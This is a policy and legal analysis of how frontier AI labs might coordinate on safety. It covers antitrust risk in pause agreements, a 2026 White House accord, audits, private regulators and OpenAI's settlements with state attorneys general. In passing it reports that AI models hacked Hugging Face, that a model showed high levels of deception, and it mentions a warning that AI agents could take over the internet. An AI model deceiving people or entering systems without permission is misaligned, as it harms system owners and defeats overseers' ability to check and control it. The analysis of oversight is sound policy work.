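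An agreement to delay a release carries the most legal risk of the three. Competitors who jointly limit what they produce usually commit a per se antitrust violation, and a court could see a pause on new models that way. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this reasoning to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

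The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each one decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to punish. If each signs a separate contract with an auditor that triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. If they all sign a pact with one another, a court might rule it illegal without considering why they signed. Felstead points out that notices, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to last, but would also give a plaintiff proof of the agreement and its terms.

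The companies might not win even under the rule of reason. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the engineers' society suggests that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to that argument from AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyer would have to advise it to risk years of litigation to test that view.

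### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an agreement of this kind on 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that a more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
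- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei accepted that parts of the second step were legally difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. The two men may have had different activities in mind, since companies can discuss security flaws without a waiver but may well need one to limit the pace of development.

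On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

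The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and that a company may slow down on its own. They object to the companies substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That claim is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

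Their weakest point is whether there was an agreement. An executive who posts that a rival is right has not necessarily promised to do anything, and Amodei's request for permission suggests he thought the difficult part had not started. OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but the three companies could have been discussing safety without limiting anyone's progress.

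The subscribers must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a ruling against consumers who said Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Their claim failed because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would have to show that better models would otherwise have reached them sooner.

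Even a doubtful claim can frighten a company when damages are tripled. Suppose ten million people paid $20 a month for a year, and a jury found that a slowdown had made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million, or 360 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. A developer could therefore pay far more for agreeing with competitors to slow down than for violating its own safety framework.

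### Exemption or guidance?

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He called such regulation "barriers to entry" that would protect established companies, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

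Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this suspicion to Amodei's outside evaluators. Paying for evaluators puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if it is the only company doing so, but if governments then require every company to use them, smaller rivals may find the cost harder to bear. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. Amodei could reply that the leader also gives up the most revenue by waiting. Legislators can answer part of the objection by exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold, but that would not help a large newcomer trying to catch up.

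The request may also have been wider than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Ferguson's FTC had already acted against shared standards in another industry. In 2025 it reviewed the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. It alleged that advertising agencies had worked through industry bodies to adopt common "brand safety" standards and keep advertising away from some publishers, and that the merger would make such coordination easier. The consent order bars Omnicom from steering advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, although each advertiser can still choose where its own advertisements appear. No court tested the FTC's theory, and political speech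 is very different from biological weapons tests. But the case suggests that an industry can't expect leniency from the FTC just because it calls a shared standard a safety measure.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting courts weigh lost competition against safety at all, partly because of the engineers' case, and feared that courts would then weigh other social goals too. A third thought developers had already shown that they would not control the risks, and preferred direct regulation.

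Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Companies have less general guidance than they used to, because the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, according to comments by CEI, a free-market research group. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

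Guidance would probably be enough for the shared test. It would offer much less reassurance to companies that agreed to delay a release, because it binds neither state attorneys general nor private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees registered research ventures the rule of reason and spares them triple damages, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that it, too, would only partly protect an agreement on pace. If Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, most of the problem would disappear, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals.

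### Industry rules with government power

In the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, Congress let trade associations in nearly every industry draft "codes of fair competition" on matters such as wages, hours and sales practices. Once the President approved a code, it bound every company in the industry, including those that opposed it. Violations were crimes, and actions that complied with a code were exempt from antitrust law. The government approved more than 500 codes in two years.

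The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of breaking the local poultry code, in part by selling an unfit chicken. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions and ended the code system. It held that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce and had delegated lawmaking with almost no instructions. The President's approval of the codes did not make the delegation lawful, because the Act gave him hardly any criteria for refusing one.

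Five years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a narrower arrangement in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided whether to adopt them. Since then, private bodies have been able to help run a regulatory system as long as a public agency stays in charge.

FINRA, which polices stockbrokers, works this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to its rules, and a firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. This supervision largely protects FINRA from antitrust claims. The New York Stock Exchange once made its members cut their direct telephone links to a Dallas broker without telling him why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) because nobody in government had the power to review its decision.

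Courts are now looking more closely at the punishments that self-regulatory bodies impose. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that an expelled firm might go out of business before it won its appeal. An AI industry body with the power to shut down a developer would face the same difficulty.

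Horse racing is the FTC's closest example. A 2020 statute had a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, regulate doping and track safety under FTC supervision. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC could reject a rule only if it conflicted with the statute. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC rewrite the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted that change in 2024 but still objected that the Authority could investigate people and bring cases without FTC control. Two other appeals courts had upheld the system.

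In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent all three cases back for reconsideration, having just decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That decision upheld a telephone subsidy fund partly because the private company that helped run it only advised the government. The reasoning helps a body that proposes rules, but is less useful to one that punishes people unless a public agency can overrule the punishment in time to matter.

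### A private regulator for AI

If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI became so important that expulsion would seriously harm a company, it would have FINRA's power over companies but not its legal protection, because it would have no government supervisor. Its founders could reduce the legal risk by limiting it to technical standards, or they could ask Congress for a statute and accept government supervision.

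Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different design, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

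Having each developer answer to its own regulator instead of to its competitors avoids much of the antitrust problem. However, a company could choose the most lenient regulator, as children's websites can choose the most lenient privacy programme. If accidents were common, the government could identify a lenient regulator by counting them. But a catastrophe might happen once in decades or never, so a careless regulator could look as successful as a careful one for years.

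Dean Ball, a policy analyst, suggested a voluntary version in 2025. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify frontier developers that chose to join. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. A developer that lost its certificate would lose this protection, which is a much heavier penalty than losing the right to display a logo. California's verification organisations follow a similar idea, with a weaker legal benefit.

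Under Ball's bargain, victims of misuse could no longer recover damages from a certified developer, and the person who attacked them might have no money. The protection would also matter little to a company that did not expect to lose such lawsuits. A legislature could limit the first problem by requiring developers to carry insurance that pays victims.

All these designs risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can easily happen when practitioners elect the people in charge, as North Carolina's dental board shows. The horseracing statute partly guards against it by requiring five of the Authority's nine board members to come from outside the industry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules. Reserving seats for smaller developers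 might ease that concern, though those developers would also have an interest in rules that cost little to follow.

The agency overseeing the private body can also be captured. It would depend on developers for most of its information about their models, and would have to compete with their salaries to hire people who could check that information. If Congress chose the FTC for this role, a tie between its two remaining commissioners could leave a bad rule in place.

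## What would make the 2026 White House accord binding?

Congress could bind all six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with a single law. Without one, regulators and government buyers would have to bind the companies one at a time, and would first need some legal or commercial leverage over each. The signatories have set deadlines for December 2026 and January 2027, but missing one would not in itself break the law.

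### What the companies signed

According to the Associated Press, President Trump signed the Accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

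The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
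2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that this stops short of supporting legislation now.

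The Accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that the companies had also agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but none of the four layers includes this. The confusion may come from an essay that month in which Amodei proposed something similar.

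### The first deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the companies met the federal Super Intelligence Force and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.

The board meeting is the accord's only commitment worded as an aim. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

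Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no set date to finish. None of the accord's deadlines had arrived by then. The order of the deadlines is odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could spend January learning how the company works, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be auditing its own work.

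President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The companies' last deadline is only a day earlier, so the report can hardly assess how well the new controls work. The group is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

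### The argument over self-policing

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called the Accord "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. He may be right about treaties, but Congress could pass a law without China's consent, and California already has a law that makes large developers follow their safety frameworks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Zuckerberg called it "a start", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

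President Trump said the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. If so, this is also a problem for the Accord, because its third layer depends on outside examination.

OpenAI's conduct offers evidence for both sides. The day before the signing, it halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown high levels of deception. But Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before its models hacked the company Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks.

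Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Even House Speaker Mike Johnson, who supports voluntary commitments, described the Accord as a "statement of principles" in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

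Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known in 2023 that voluntary pledges would not be enough, and had followed them with an executive order. President Trump later revoked that order. The evidence supports Buchanan, because the companies promised in 2023 to test their models and still discovered most of the 2026 incidents only after they had happened. The Accord may also change little, since the companies were already taking some of its steps.

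### Can anyone enforce the four layers?

An enforceable commitment needs precise terms, a way to detect a breach, someone with the power to act on it, and a consequence. None of the Accord's layers has all four.

| Layer | Precise terms | Detection | Power to act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company decides what counts as "robust" | The internal team and the auditor | The company's managers and board | Repairs, if the board insists |
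| Internal team | A team must exist by 31 December, but it could be two people | The auditor, and the public if the company names the team | The company's managers and board | None stated |
| External auditor | The company must hire one by 31 December, for an audit of any depth | The public can learn of the hiring but may never see the audit | The board | None stated |
| Board committee | A committee must exist, but its first meeting is only an aim | Outsiders can't normally read its papers | Shareholders, to a limited extent | None stated |

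The layers check one another, but every report can stay inside the company. If an auditor finds that a control has failed and the board committee does nothing, the Accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell. Shareholders may not be much help either. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

The promise to hire an auditor is the easiest to check. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor monitors its models, but it has no auditor, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deception. But the company could avoid the accusation by hiring a small firm to spend a few days reading its policies.

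### What a serious audit requires

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. They found that developers can currently influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

Under one proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before release. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction. The Accord's examples mostly concern misuse and unintended behaviour.

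An audit can also be more or less thorough, so Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly vouch for one system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the techniques for the third or fourth level. A company that hires an "auditor" under the Accord could choose the first level or something weaker.

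Even a good audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may change the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring between the main assessments, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

The proposed safeguards for auditor independence include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more auditing. But their concern about independence is reasonable, given that an assessor paid by Facebook found the company's privacy programme adequate while apps were still collecting data about users' friends.

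Companies may also commit to less outside scrutiny when the commitment is legally binding. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate framework for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit mission, compared it with the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to work with outsiders on evaluations and safeguard testing. Under the legal framework, OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". A law or order that requires an audit should therefore set the audit's terms rather than leave them to the company.

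### Turning the auditor promise into an order

Suppose Dunmore, the AI developer in the earlier examples, told customers that an independent auditor checked its models when none did. The FTC could accuse it of deception and negotiate a consent order. Compulsory audits would be fencing-in relief, closely related to the false claim. The clause might read:

1. Within 60 days of this order, Dunmore must hire an auditor that the FTC has approved, under a contract that contains the terms below.
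2. The auditor must assess whether Dunmore's controls stop its models from helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and from entering computer systems without permission. The assessment must cover every frontier model that Dunmore trains, including those it uses only internally.
3. The auditor must not own shares in Dunmore or sell it other services, and nobody on the audit may have worked for Dunmore in the past two years. Dunmore may not dismiss the auditor without the FTC's consent.
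4. Dunmore must provide any model, training record, test result, incident log or staff interview that the auditor requests, within five working days.
5. The auditor must finish its first assessment within 180 days of this order and another every year. It must send the full report to the FTC and to Dunmore's board on the same day.
6. Dunmore must notify the FTC and the auditor at least 30 days before it weakens a control, and within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered an outside system without permission.
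7. If the auditor reports that a control has failed, Dunmore may not release any model that depends on that control until the auditor or the FTC confirms in writing that Dunmore has fixed it.

The order would bind Dunmore but not the auditor, so the auditor's contract has to set out its duties. The second term covers internal models because the ones that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The fifth prevents an arrangement like Google's, which let it hold on to most of its privacy assessments unless the FTC asked for them. Under the sixth, the FTC would learn that a control was being weakened before the change was made, whereas SB 53 lets a developer publish a weaker framework up to 30 days after the change.

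Civil penalties alone might not be enough. If Dunmore caused its first assessment to finish 60 days late, the maximum penalty at one violation a day would be about $3.2 million, which is very little for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Delaying a release would cost it far more, so the seventh term would probably be the strongest deterrent.

That term would also give the auditor a lot of power. An overcautious auditor could hold back a safe model for months, so the term would let the FTC lift the hold too, although the FTC would need staff who understood the dispute. Good auditors may be just as hard to find. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the most urgent problems. Six of the world's largest AI and chip companies have promised to hire an auditor by the same date.

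### Five routes to a binding duty

A regulator could put this clause in a consent order, and similar terms could go into a settlement with state attorneys general, a statute, a government purchasing contract or a code that companies opt into.

| Route | What it needs | Who is bound | Speed | How long it lasts | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consent order | A suspected violation, such as deception | The accused company | Months or years | Usually 20 years, unless the commissioners end it early | Up to $53,088 per violation, counted daily if it continues |
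| State settlement | A suspected violation of state law, or a transaction the state can oppose | The company that signs | About a year for OpenAI | As the parties agree | As the parties agree, and contempt if the company defies a court |
| Statute | Enough votes in a legislature | Every company within its terms | Often years | Until a legislature repeals or overrides it | Whatever the legislature chooses |
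| Purchasing contract | A company that wants to sell to the government | The supplier | Fairly fast for new contracts | The length of the contract | Loss of the contract, and damages |
| Opt-in code | A statute behind the code, then the company's consent | Companies that join | Fast only once the statute exists | Until the company leaves | Often light, to attract members |

An FTC order binds only the company the FTC accused, so binding all six signatories would take six cases. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but it might struggle to find grounds for a similar case against Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Six orders would still leave out Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign the accord. And if the FTC settled with only one developer, that company would have to pay for audits and delay releases while its rivals did neither.

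The Accord could make a first case easier because the signatories have made public promises with dates attached. But a company that openly admits in January that it has not hired an auditor may not have misled anyone.

A statute avoids both problems, since it can cover every developer and apply even when no one has lied. According to Crowell & Moring, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluations. Illinois already requires outside audits. In September, however, Duball reported that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House report's ideas for legislation "obsolete". That is a good reason not to write specific tests into a law, but a duty to hire an independent auditor would not become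 obsolete so quickly.

The White House has also avoided compulsory requirements in its own orders. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the president's statement that the testing framework does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

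The administration could act without Congress through its purchasing contracts. Companies that want to work on America.gov, the government's new website with a chatbot for public services, must already follow a zero-data-retention policy, according to Crowell & Moring. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audits to such conditions, with the strictest requirements for areas like health and defence. A supplier that falsely certified an audit to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

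A contract that applies only to the model the government buys would not cover a developer's internal experiments. Officials would have to ask for an audit of the whole company, which a developer with enough private customers might refuse. Officials may also hesitate to cancel a contract for a model their staff use every day.

An opt-in code would be closest to the Accord. Congress could make the four layers legally binding on any company that joined, and the six signatories would find it awkward to refuse what they had already promised. But companies could leave, as Google left the fact-checking commitments in the EU's disinformation code. Congress could require a year's notice before a company withdraws, though fewer companies might then join.

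### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI has already accepted binding safety duties in a settlement with Delaware and California. The states had leverage because OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit controlled the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new for-profit company.

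OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the following safety duties:

- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
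- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The Accord's fourth layer is a board committee that gets problems fixed. OpenAI already has a stronger version, a committee that can stop a release.

OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its mission and make senior managers available to the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the for-profit company's mission, any limit on the nonprofit's existing right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general's office can hire experts to review these proposals at the nonprofit's expense.

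The notice duties mostly protect OpenAI's structure, not its safety practices. The nonprofit must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require notice before OpenAI weakens its safety framework. It also contains no specific duty to report safety incidents, and it limits expert reviews to proposals that need 21 days' notice. The nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares. Its board may give these up, and Bonta would then have about three weeks to respond.

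Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The only parties are Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI, so a customer or employee probably could not sue under it. The memorandum does not set a penalty for a breach. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to stop releases, Bonta could ask a judge to restore it, and OpenAI would risk contempt if it defied the order. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it.

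Delaware obtained similar terms as a condition of not objecting. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the limit on what directors may consider, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Jennings can enforce Delaware's terms on behalf of OpenAI's beneficiaries, and Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

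The committee has used its power at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The Hugging Face hack exposed a weakness in the arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests in late June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee could have demanded better safeguards if someone had told it about the problem, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they had their own staff. In September, OpenAI had also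 not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, though it had until late October to do so.

Bonta based his main claims in the November lawsuit over the hack on laws that apply to any AI company doing business in California, not on the memorandum. The attorneys general could not easily get a similar memorandum from the other five signatories, because none of them is a charity's subsidiary that needs permission to restructure.
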